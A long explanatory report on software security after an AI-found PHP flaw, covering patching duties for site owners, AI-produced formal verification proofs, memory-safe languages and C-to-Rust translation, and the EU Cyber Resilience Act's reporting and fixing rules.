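Fixing PHP2Shell required updating PHP, not reviewing settings. On the morning of 21 October, the owner of a small PHP site first had to find out who was responsible for that update. The update button in WordPress updates WordPress but not PHP. On most rented web space, the hosting company installs PHP, and Whittaker reports that the biggest hosts received the fixes early. Their customers only had to check the host's status page or ask whether it had installed the fix.

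Owners who ran the server themselves had more to do. Before the release at 14:00 UTC, they could make a backup, check which PHP version they had and where its updates came from, and decide whether to close the site. The wiki explain xkcd and the bookmarking service Pinboard went offline, while the forum 4chan stopped accepting posts but stayed readable. Blocking posts would protect a site only if the server also sent visitors stored copies of its pages without running PHP.

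After the release, the owner had to install the packages, restart PHP so that the old code stopped running, and check the installed version against the distributor's notice. An owner whose site had stayed online also had to look for signs of a break-in and, if they found any, change the database password and other keys on the server.

Some owners got their PHP packages from a repository run by one volunteer, Remi. Mowshowitz quotes the PHP Foundation, which warned that the repository would have no updates that day and advised users to switch to a distributor's packages or build PHP from source. Someone who had never built PHP could easily have broken their site by trying. Remi managed to prepare the updates after all. For a hobby site, the simplest choice would have been to take the site offline for the day and wait for the updates.

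Sites on old PHP versions had the hardest time. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, used Claude to adapt the fixes to its older PHP versions and used local models to run simulated attacks. It returned after a brief outage, but it had experienced staff working through the night, which a village choir does not. If the choir's site hasn't changed in years, somebody can save the pages as plain files and stop using PHP. If the site needs forms or a shop, a host that updates PHP for its customers is safer. PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, which was a good reason not to rely on a site's owner being available to install every update.

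### Whose job is it?

A fair objection to this advice is that it asks people to make up for flaws in software they don't control. On 22 October, the American laboratory company Quest Diagnostics reported that someone had accessed patient records without authorisation. Even patients with perfect passwords could not have prevented this. Gupta (2026), in *A digital security checklist for the AI age*, tells readers that even if nobody targets them personally, the companies they use for e-mail or banking are increasingly likely to be hacked. ABC News concedes that people can't personally defend against many of these attacks.

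Following security advice also takes time. In 2009 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that it is often rational for people to ignore such advice. He estimated that if internet users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth about a hundred times what phishing stole. Cheaper attacks may have changed that ratio, but his argument still counts against advice that requires constant vigilance, though much less against one-time steps such as turning on automatic updates.

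Makers and service providers can usually do the same work with far less effort. When Google turned on two-step verification for 150 million people, none of them had to find the setting. A router maker can turn on automatic updates before the box leaves the factory, and a host can update PHP for thousands of sites at once. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. People can't correct that from home, so companies should have to ship secure products and keep fixing them, as EU law has begun to require.

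Companies can't do everything for a household. Family members have to agree among themselves to hang up and call back before sending money, and they have to identify the photographs they most want to keep. Banks and other providers can remind people to do these things and make them easier, but can't force people to do them.

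## Proofs for 123 libraries: removing flaws instead of patching them

PHP's maintainers fixed PHP2Shell in October and had seven more critical flaws to patch in November. Each new AI model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so a maintainer who only patches may never finish. Programmers can also remove a whole class of flaws at once, by proving that a program contains none of them or by using a language that doesn't permit them. Both methods are decades old, but they took too much expert work for most software until AI models could do much of it.

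### A proof about a list

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. The statement of that property is called the specification.

Suppose a program keeps a list of n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and a function returns item i on request. In the C language, nothing stops the function from reading item n, which doesn't exist. It then returns whatever comes next in memory, possibly a password. The property to prove is that 0 ≤ i < n every time the function reads the list.

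Now suppose the programmer mistakenly made the function check that 0 ≤ i ≤ n. A tester takes a list of ten items and asks for items 0, 3, 9 and 500. The function returns the first three and refuses the last, so all four tests pass. Only a request for item 10 would reveal the mistake. Someone who tries to prove the property gets stuck on exactly that case, i = n, because i ≤ n doesn't imply i < n.

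Once the programmer corrects the check, the proof is short. If i passes the check, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the read is safe. If i fails it, the function reads nothing. The argument doesn't depend on particular values, so it covers every list and request, whereas the tests covered four requests to one list.

A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof describes the computer wrongly. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a programmer at Google, reported a bug in Java's standard method for searching a sorted list. A well-known textbook had proved the method correct, but the proof assumed that numbers could grow without limit. In a real computer, adding two very large positions in the list produced a negative number. So some researchers now prove properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs.

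### What Claude proved

Anthropic did this with Theorem, a start-up that sells verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs and checking for crashes. It does this through small test programs, each of which passes its input to one part of a library. Claude turned these tests into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such programs and show that each one exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than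 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

According to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Claude wrote about a billion lines of proof in Rocq, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Nobody could read that much. Jason Gross, Theorem's co-founder, told VentureBeat that he wouldn't know how to review even 60,000 lines of ordinary code. But people don't need to read the proofs, because the checker goes through every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction* considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the proof fails the check and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine thoroughly. People still have to read the specification, since the checker can't determine whether it describes what they wanted.

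Some of the libraries had bugs that Claude had to patch before it could prove anything. A few of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, even though OSS-Fuzz had been testing the libraries. When Claude patched a library, the proof applies only to the patched version, and users benefit only if the maintainers accept the patch and release it.

### How far the proofs reach

The 239 test programs average about two per library, and a program that uses a library differently may run code that no proof covers. The 64 MB limit matters less, because a website can reject larger files before passing them on.

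The test programs are also single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. Many real programs run several threads at once, which can invalidate the proof about the list. For example, one thread could check that i < n, but another could shorten the list before the first reads item i, which no longer exists.

Anthropic and Theorem proved their results for RISC-V processors, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a more complicated version of the basic C routines. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder x86 proofs are. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V setup and 316 in the x86 one. After about six weeks, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 had a proof for one complete x86 program, and that proof assumes the exact processor in their test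 machine.

Progress on ARM, which most phones use, has been faster. In *AlphaProof Code*, published on 10 November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The agents proved, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. They did this without changing Signal's code to make it easier to verify. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust only about 26,000, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor.

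### Compared with 20 person-years

The usual example of what verification used to cost is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 435 lines of code per person-year, or about $460 per line if a person-year costs $200,000.

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries | Signal |
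|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the proofs | Researchers | Claude | Google DeepMind's AI agents |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About a billion | 6.5 million |
| What they prove | The kernel does what its specification requires | 239 test programs exit normally | The encryption has the protections it promises |

Anthropic's announcement has 15 authors. If all of them had worked on the project full-time for six months, it would have taken 7.5 person-years, or about three weeks per library. This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the cost of running Claude. Comparing it with seL4 also makes the new method look better than it should, because seL4's researchers proved much more. A kernel that never crashed but gave every program access to every file would satisfy the property that Claude proved, but not seL4's specification.

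### Languages that prevent memory errors

A programmer can get some of the same protection without writing a proof. In a memory-safe language such as Java, Python or Rust, a program can't read past the end of a list or use a piece of memory after giving it up. Rust checks the list index at each read and stops the program if the index is out of range. Its compiler, which turns source code into a program, rejects code that might use memory after giving it up. Rust programs run about as fast as C programs, so Rust can replace C where Java or Python would be too slow.

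Memory errors make up around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP. IFP also reports that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of all vulnerabilities in Google's Android in six years. Google's yearly count of memory flaws fell too, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common.

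Google achieved this by writing new code in memory-safe languages and continuing to fix the old code, without rewriting most of Android. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured an average flaw lifetime of about four years, which suggests why this works. If a project stopped adding memory flaws today and found its old ones at that rate, about 22% would remain after six years (e^(−6/4)).

In November 2025, Google reported about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. Even if the true Rust rate were 50 times higher, it would still be one-hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

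Rust programmers can switch off some of the language's protections in blocks of code marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware. About two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software come from these blocks, according to a June presentation on the website of Lean (2026), another language for writing and checking proofs. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers write down what an unsafe block relies on in a form that Lean can check. Until now, programmers have recorded this only in English comments.

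### From C to Rust

Old C code will be around for decades unless somebody translates it. DARPA's *TRACTOR* describes a research programme to translate it into Rust automatically, with results as good as a skilled Rust programmer's.

Translating C to Rust is difficult because C leaves out information that Rust requires. A C function may receive the address of a list without its length, or without any indication of which part of the program should free the memory later. A simple translator copies the C code's structure into unsafe blocks, which produces Rust with the same flaws. The academic overview *Automatically Translating C to Rust* finds that automatic tools help but produce unsafe code that Rust programmers wouldn't write.

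A language model can often infer the missing information from the rest of the program. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* presents a tool that uses a model for the translation itself, because no conventional program can turn all C into safe Rust. But the model may guess wrong, so somebody has to check that the new program does what the old one did. Researchers on ForCLift, another DARPA-funded project, want translations that allow formal verification, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025).

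IFP's proposed Great Refactor would use such tools to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. A non-profit with tens of staff would start with libraries that many products depend on but few people maintain, such as those that read files or handle network traffic. It would test the translations, have experts review them, and help maintainers and Linux distributors switch. According to daily.dev, the project still needed the $100 million by the spring of 2026. The site also reported that AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with supervision. The project's 100 million lines would make 20,000 pieces of that size, although models have improved since then.

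Translating a library doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. For about four years, the curl project offered an experimental version of its web-traffic code that relied on a Rust library. The project dropped that version at the end of 2024 because too few users and developers were interested.

### Which attacks would have failed?

Several attacks from earlier sections show where these methods help:

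| Flaw or attack | Would a memory-safe language have stopped it? | What a proof would have had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Yes | The server never reads past the end of a request |
| The Windows flaw that WannaCry used, 2017 | Yes | Incoming data never overwrites other memory |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Probably, outside unsafe blocks | PHP never uses half-built or outdated data |
| The Struts flaw at Equifax, 2017 | No, Struts was already in Java | Text from a visitor never runs as a command |
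| The GitLab flaw, 2026 | No, GitLab is mostly in Ruby, also memory-safe | Nobody without an account can change a project |
| Stolen passwords at 23andMe, 2023 | No | Nothing useful, because the software worked as designed |

Heartbleed was almost exactly the mistake in the list example. A visitor could send a short message and claim it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and the server would send back that many bytes from its memory.

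Stopping the attack doesn't always keep the program running. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike file made the company's software read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty. Rust would have blocked the read, but the program usually stops when that happens, and software that stops so deep inside Windows can crash the whole computer. A proof would have required the programmers to deal with the twenty-first value beforehand.

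Permission errors are harder to rule out because no general rule covers them. Suppose the list contains customers' bills, and a customer asks for bill 7, which belongs to someone else. The read satisfies 0 ≤ i < n, so it passes both Rust's check and the proof's. Someone has to specify that customers may read only their own bills, then add exceptions for accountants, parents and the police. If they forget that employees can leave the company, the proof may guarantee that former employees keep their access. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing such specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They work for a verification company that is paid to help write specifications, but the billing example supports their point.

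Flaws can also survive in the code around the verified part. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. Proofs about a complete compiled program reduce this risk because they include the supporting code, but they still rely on a description of the processor and the operating system.

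Keles is therefore not very reassured when someone calls a system "formally verified", though he is optimistic about the method. Customers should ask which property the maker proved, for which version and under what assumptions. A maker that can't answer in a paragraph has probably not proved much that matters to its customers.

### The price for the most used software

The Great Refactor's budget is $1 per line, compared with seL4's $460. That is tight even if translation costs nothing. IFP expects human review to be the main limit and sets aside about 70% of the money for expert staff. If a specialist can carefully review 200 lines an hour, reading all 100 million lines once takes 500,000 hours, or about 280 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that would take all $70 million of the staff budget and leave nothing for helping maintainers switch. The organisation would have to trust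 automatic checks for much of the code or translate less of it, and the Linux kernel alone has around 40 million lines.

IFP expects savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Avoiding a memory flaw therefore saves $27,000 on average, so IFP must expect about 74,000 such flaws in 100 million lines of code. That is 740 per million lines, somewhat below Google's figure for Android, so the estimate is reasonable if people adopt the new libraries. If attackers exploited 1% of flaws, as VulnCheck found for flaws discovered with AI, the savings would be nearly $4 billion.

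Under the same assumptions, reviewing a single important library of 200,000 lines would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months for one specialist. Testing, maintenance and persuading users could easily stretch the switch to two years. Verifying the library at seL4's pace would take 460 person-years. Claude's proofs suggest that proving a basic property, such as the absence of memory errors, now takes weeks or months of people's time, plus computing. Proving a full specification of what the library should do would take longer, but there are still too few examples to say how much.

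*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making concrete plans to get the verified code adopted. It also suggests exploring other measures that work on larger programs and reliably deliver results sooner.

### Should this come before faster patching?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may no longer have to depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois is another company that works on verification, so it has a stake in this claim, but its argument is good. Next year's model may find flaws that today's best model misses, so defenders who rely on searching have to keep doing it. A sound proof that a program has no memory errors holds against every future model, including one that only attackers have. Completing the proof also requires removing memory errors that nobody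 had found, so they never need an embargo, an advisory or an emergency update.

However, prevention is slow, and attackers already have GLM-5.3. In early November, maintainers still hadn't released fixes for most of the findings Anthropic had reported to them. The Great Refactor's $100 million could instead pay about 130 maintainers $150,000 a year for five years, whereas PHP's libraries share one engineer. Prevention also involves the same installation delay as patching, since IFP acknowledges that owners have to install a Rust library just as they would a patch. The camera whose manufacturer went bankrupt won't get a Rust library or a patch.

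If there is money for only one of these in the coming year, it should go to paying people to fix known flaws. Writing new code in a memory-safe language doesn't have to wait, since it needs no separate programme and has worked for Android. Some verification is also useful immediately, because a failed proof points to a bug. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short requests to have Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of one of the company's programs, which led to 16 sets of fixes.

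Proofs can also make patching safer. When a maintainer changes verified code, the checker shows whether the old proof still works, and if it doesn't, a model can try to repair the proof. This matters most for small libraries that read untrusted files, such as image decoders. A memory error in one can expose every product that includes it, and the property to prove takes only a few lines to state.

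## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal duties to report and fix flaws

A company that rewrites its software in Rust or keeps fixing old products pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a flaw turns up in 400,000 home routers, and the maker can write and deliver a fix for €200,000, or 50 cents per router. Without the fix, owners who want to be safe have to buy a new router for perhaps €80, or €32 million in total if they all do. The maker may still not fix the flaw, because it loses little when someone hijacks a router it sold years ago. A legal duty to supply the fix gives the work to the maker, which can do it most cheaply, though it will probably add the 50 cents to the router's price.

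The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) creates such a duty for most products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are using. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. Neither date had changed as of 7 December 2026, according to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### Who has to do what

The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that a business supplies in the EU, even for free. Whoever sells a product under their own name counts as its manufacturer, so a supermarket that puts its brand on an imported camera takes on all of a manufacturer's duties. Other importers and shops must check that the product carries the CE marking, by which the manufacturer declares that it meets EU rules.

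The Act doesn't cover cars or medical devices, such as a hospital's infusion pumps, because they have their own rules. It also leaves out most online services that aren't part of a product. For example, it would cover a copy of GitLab that a company runs itself, but mostly not GitLab's hosted service.

From December 2027, manufacturers must:

- sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings
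- turn on automatic security updates by default where users would expect them, and let users switch them off
- keep a machine-readable list of the main software components in each product
- fix flaws "without delay" and supply the updates free of charge
- give people a contact address for reporting flaws, and follow a policy of coordinated disclosure

Manufacturers are also responsible for components that other people wrote. A firewall company whose product contains PHP has to fix any PHP flaw in that product. If the company finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. Maintainers will get more reports as a result, but some should come with a patch.

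The ban on *known* exploitable flaws could give makers a reason not to look for flaws. The Act counters this by requiring regular, effective security tests, but it does not specify which ones. Now that a capable AI model costs little to run, a maker that has never scanned its own code will find it harder to argue that its tests were effective.

### How long the fixes last

A manufacturer has to handle flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its useful life is shorter. The Act's preamble names routers among the products that often need support for longer. The manufacturer chooses the period, and must document its reasons and tell buyers the month and year support ends. A router maker has an incentive to choose five years, but the European Commission can set a higher minimum for a type of product if the periods manufacturers choose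 look too short.

The support period starts when the maker first supplies the unit, so someone who buys a router that has spent a year in a warehouse will get four years of fixes instead of five. Buyers therefore have good reason to check the date on the box.

When support ends, the act only encourages makers to consider releasing the source code so that others can continue the work. A company that is closing down must warn its customers beforehand if it can. With such a warning, owners of the camera whose manufacturer went bankrupt would have known to replace it, but they still wouldn't have received a patch.

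### Lighter rules for open source

The European Union treats open-source software as a commercial product only if its maker earns money from it. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act. Organisations that give long-term support to projects used in commercial products are called stewards. The Apache Software Foundation and the PHP Foundation probably qualify.

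A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. From 11 December 2027, it must also report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Nobody can fine a steward for breaking these rules.

Some projects may find it hard to tell which rules apply to them. Charging more for technical support than it costs to provide can make a product commercial, so a project that pays its developers from support contracts, as curl does, should get legal advice. The Act provides no funding for maintainers, but a manufacturer that can be fined over an unpatched library has a new reason to pay someone to maintain it.

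### Penalties

A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €600 million. Authorities can also take a product off the market, which might hurt a small company more than a fine. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

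Most makers will assess their own products. Only riskier products, such as firewalls, need a check by an independent body. Enforcement therefore depends on national authorities having enough staff to examine products after they go on sale. CircleID's *Unfolding Forensics of a Lawfare Train Wreck* argues that the Act's broad duties may make it hard to enforce. Weak enforcement is a real risk for the thousands of cheap devices that inspectors will never examine, but less of one for large companies, which have a lot to lose.

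### A router maker's three reports

Fernhill, an invented company based in Ireland, sells home routers in ten EU countries. On a Monday morning, an internet provider tells it that dozens of customers' routers are sending strange traffic. At three that afternoon, Fernhill's engineers establish that intruders got in through a flaw in the router's settings page. Fernhill now knows that attackers are exploiting the flaw, so the Act's reporting deadlines start to run.

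| Deadline | What Fernhill has to report |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. (24 hours) | That attackers are exploiting a flaw in this router, and the countries where Fernhill knows it is sold |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. (72 hours) | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, what Fernhill has done, what owners can do, and how sensitive the information is |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | The flaw's severity and impact, anything Fernhill knows about the attackers, and details of the fix |

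Fernhill's final report is due 14 days after it releases a fix. That is day 25 if the fix comes out on day 11, and day 74 if the fix takes 60 days. This deadline therefore doesn't make Fernhill work any faster on the fix.

Fernhill files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to Ireland's national incident-response team and ENISA at the same time, and the Irish team normally passes it on to the teams in the other nine countries. Filing a report doesn't by itself increase Fernhill's legal liability, which removes one reason not to report.

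Fernhill also has to tell affected owners about the flaw and how to protect themselves, for example by switching off remote access to the settings page. If Fernhill takes too long, the response team may tell them instead. This may be the most useful part of the rule for households, since most people would otherwise never learn that someone was attacking their router.

The rule depends on the maker investigating. If Fernhill had ignored the provider's message for two weeks, it might have claimed that it didn't yet know about any attack. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw on her own router doesn't trigger the duty to report, because it covers only malicious use.

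### The first three months

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September, the day the duty began. Markovic describes a basic first version with an English-only web form, which companies have to fill in by hand because their own systems can't submit reports automatically. A company that picks the wrong country's response team may have to file again, losing time against a 24-hour deadline. A new user can file up to 20 reports before the team has verified who they are, so a company that hasn't registered in advance can still report its first emergency on time.

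The Act doesn't require ENISA to publish a running count of the reports. ENISA's first analysis of trends and the Commission's assessment of how well the platform works are both due by September 2028. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the reports have helped anyone stop an attack.

Companies may also have to report the same break-in under the EU's laws on data protection, critical services and finance. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal to let them file all these reports in one place. According to Conventus Law, this would build on ENISA's platform. In June 2026 the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate EU laws, was still discussing whether each country should have its own entry point. Some manufacturers also want the Act to cover fewer products. In *digital fitness check*, a paper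 for the German industry federation BDI, Dose, Halada and colleagues ask the EU to remove "non-critical" products from it. But a product's purpose is a poor guide to its risk, because even a cheap, harmless-looking camera can give an intruder a way into the rest of a home network.

### A list that spies would like to read

The Commission's original draft, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), would have made companies send details of exploited flaws to ENISA within 24 hours, even if no fix existed. In October 2023, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to a current list of unfixed flaws, and that the list would attract spies and criminals. They also feared that governments would use the flaws for their own spying.

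The final text has several safeguards. The first report contains hardly any technical detail. A national team can delay passing a report on if spreading it would be dangerous, such as while the maker is finishing a patch. A separate regulation now sets the conditions for such delays, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only the product's name and the general nature of the attack. Details of unfixed flaws may go only to people who need them.

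These safeguards answer part of the objection. At least one attacker already knows each flaw on the list, so the list leaves out the much larger number that only defenders have found. It may also be fairly short. CISA has added about 1,800 exploited flaws to its catalogue in five years, or roughly 360 a year. If the EU received reports at that rate and fixes took 30 days on average, the list would hold about 30 unfixed flaws at any time. The true number could be quite different, because CISA's catalogue includes many flaws that already had fixes, while the Act covers more products.

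But the EU wrote these safeguards in 2024, when most attackers could do little with a vague description. In October 2026, Chainguard found PHP2Shell the same night it heard that something was coming in PHP. A thief who learned only that attackers were getting into Fernhill's routers through the settings page would know which part of the software to have a model search. So even the shortened report that ENISA receives should be protected as carefully as a full one.

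The Act also lacks the explicit ban the experts had asked for on governments using reports for their own spying. A company therefore has to trust every country that receives its report not to use it for spying. The EU could add the ban without weakening any of the warnings.

### Attacks that start within days

A 24-hour reporting deadline is short enough to be useful when attackers exploit a zero-day, because response teams in ten countries can warn internet providers and look for hijacked routers while Fernhill is still writing the fix.

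The reporting duty helps much less against attacks that follow a patch. GitLab released its fix on a Monday in August, and attackers were using the flaw by Wednesday. If the rule had already applied, GitLab's first report would have been due on Thursday at the earliest, three days after it publicly told users to update.

For such attacks, the duties that start in 2027 matter more, especially automatic updates. The Act's weak point is that it sets no deadline in days for fixes, whereas CISA gives American agencies three days to install the most urgent ones. The Act requires fixes "without delay", which depends on the risk. When exploits took weeks to write, a phone maker could perhaps have defended taking two months to pass on a public fix. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build its attacks on Firefox, so authorities should now treat two months as too long. A fixed limit would be clearer,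 but it could push makers to rush patches for flaws as complicated as PHP2Shell.

Where possible, makers must also release security fixes separately from new features. Users are more likely to install a small update that changes nothing they can see. Separate fixes also leave attackers fewer changes to search through, but they are probably still worthwhile, because a strong model can find the fix even when it is mixed in with new features.

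### The router already in the hallway

The reporting duty applies to every covered product, whatever its age. The duty to fix flaws applies only to units that a maker supplies from 11 December 2027, or to older ones substantially modified after that date. If attackers exploit a flaw in a router bought in December 2026, its maker has to report the flaw and warn the owner, but the Act doesn't require the maker to fix it.

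The date applies to each unit, so Fernhill can't keep selling a 2025 model in 2028 unless that model meets the new rules. But it could ship a large stock to shops in November 2027, and those routers would stay outside the main rules for as long as people used them. If households replace their routers every seven years, at a steady rate, only about 43% of homes (3/7) will have a covered one by the end of 2030. Internet providers could speed this up by replacing the oldest routers they rent out.

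### What the United States does instead

The United States has no general law like this one. In 2024, CISA invited software companies to sign a voluntary pledge to improve their security within a year, for example by removing default passwords, and 68 signed at the start. After 2021, the federal government also began to require its software suppliers to declare that they developed software securely, but in January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide. A pledge is quick to introduce and easy to change when attacks change, but the companies most likely to sign already care about security, and a company that makes €20 cameras has no reason to sign.

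American customers can sue, but software licences usually exclude or limit the maker's liability. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage in 2024 cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any damages in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which can override such a cap but is hard to prove.

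The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to stop large software makers from excluding liability in their contracts. The law would have shielded companies from lawsuits if they followed an agreed standard for secure development. Congress didn't pass such a law during Biden's term. Murphy and Stone's proposal to let people sue after a careless loss of their data has a similar aim, but it targets the companies that hold the data.

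Carelessness is hard to judge in software because all large programs have flaws. American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that scanning a product with a good model and checking the results costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of preventing a $5 million loss. The expected saving is $50,000, so skipping the scan would be negligent. Ten years ago, the same search might have cost $500,000 in experts' time, and skipping it would have been reasonable. By making the search cheaper, AI models raise the standard that a court could expect of a software maker.

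Liability has drawbacks as a main remedy because lawsuits take years, victims often can't prove which flaw the attacker used, and a small firm may go bankrupt before it pays anyone. It works better alongside set duties that a company must meet before anything goes wrong, and the EU is combining the two. A separate directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files caused by defective software, including when the maker failed to supply a security update. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, a year before the duty to fix flaws begins. It doesn't cover stolen data or a company's lost business, which are the most common results of a break-in.

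Americans may also benefit from the European rules. A company that sells the same router in Europe and the United States has to write security updates for its European customers, and it can send them to its American customers at almost no extra cost.
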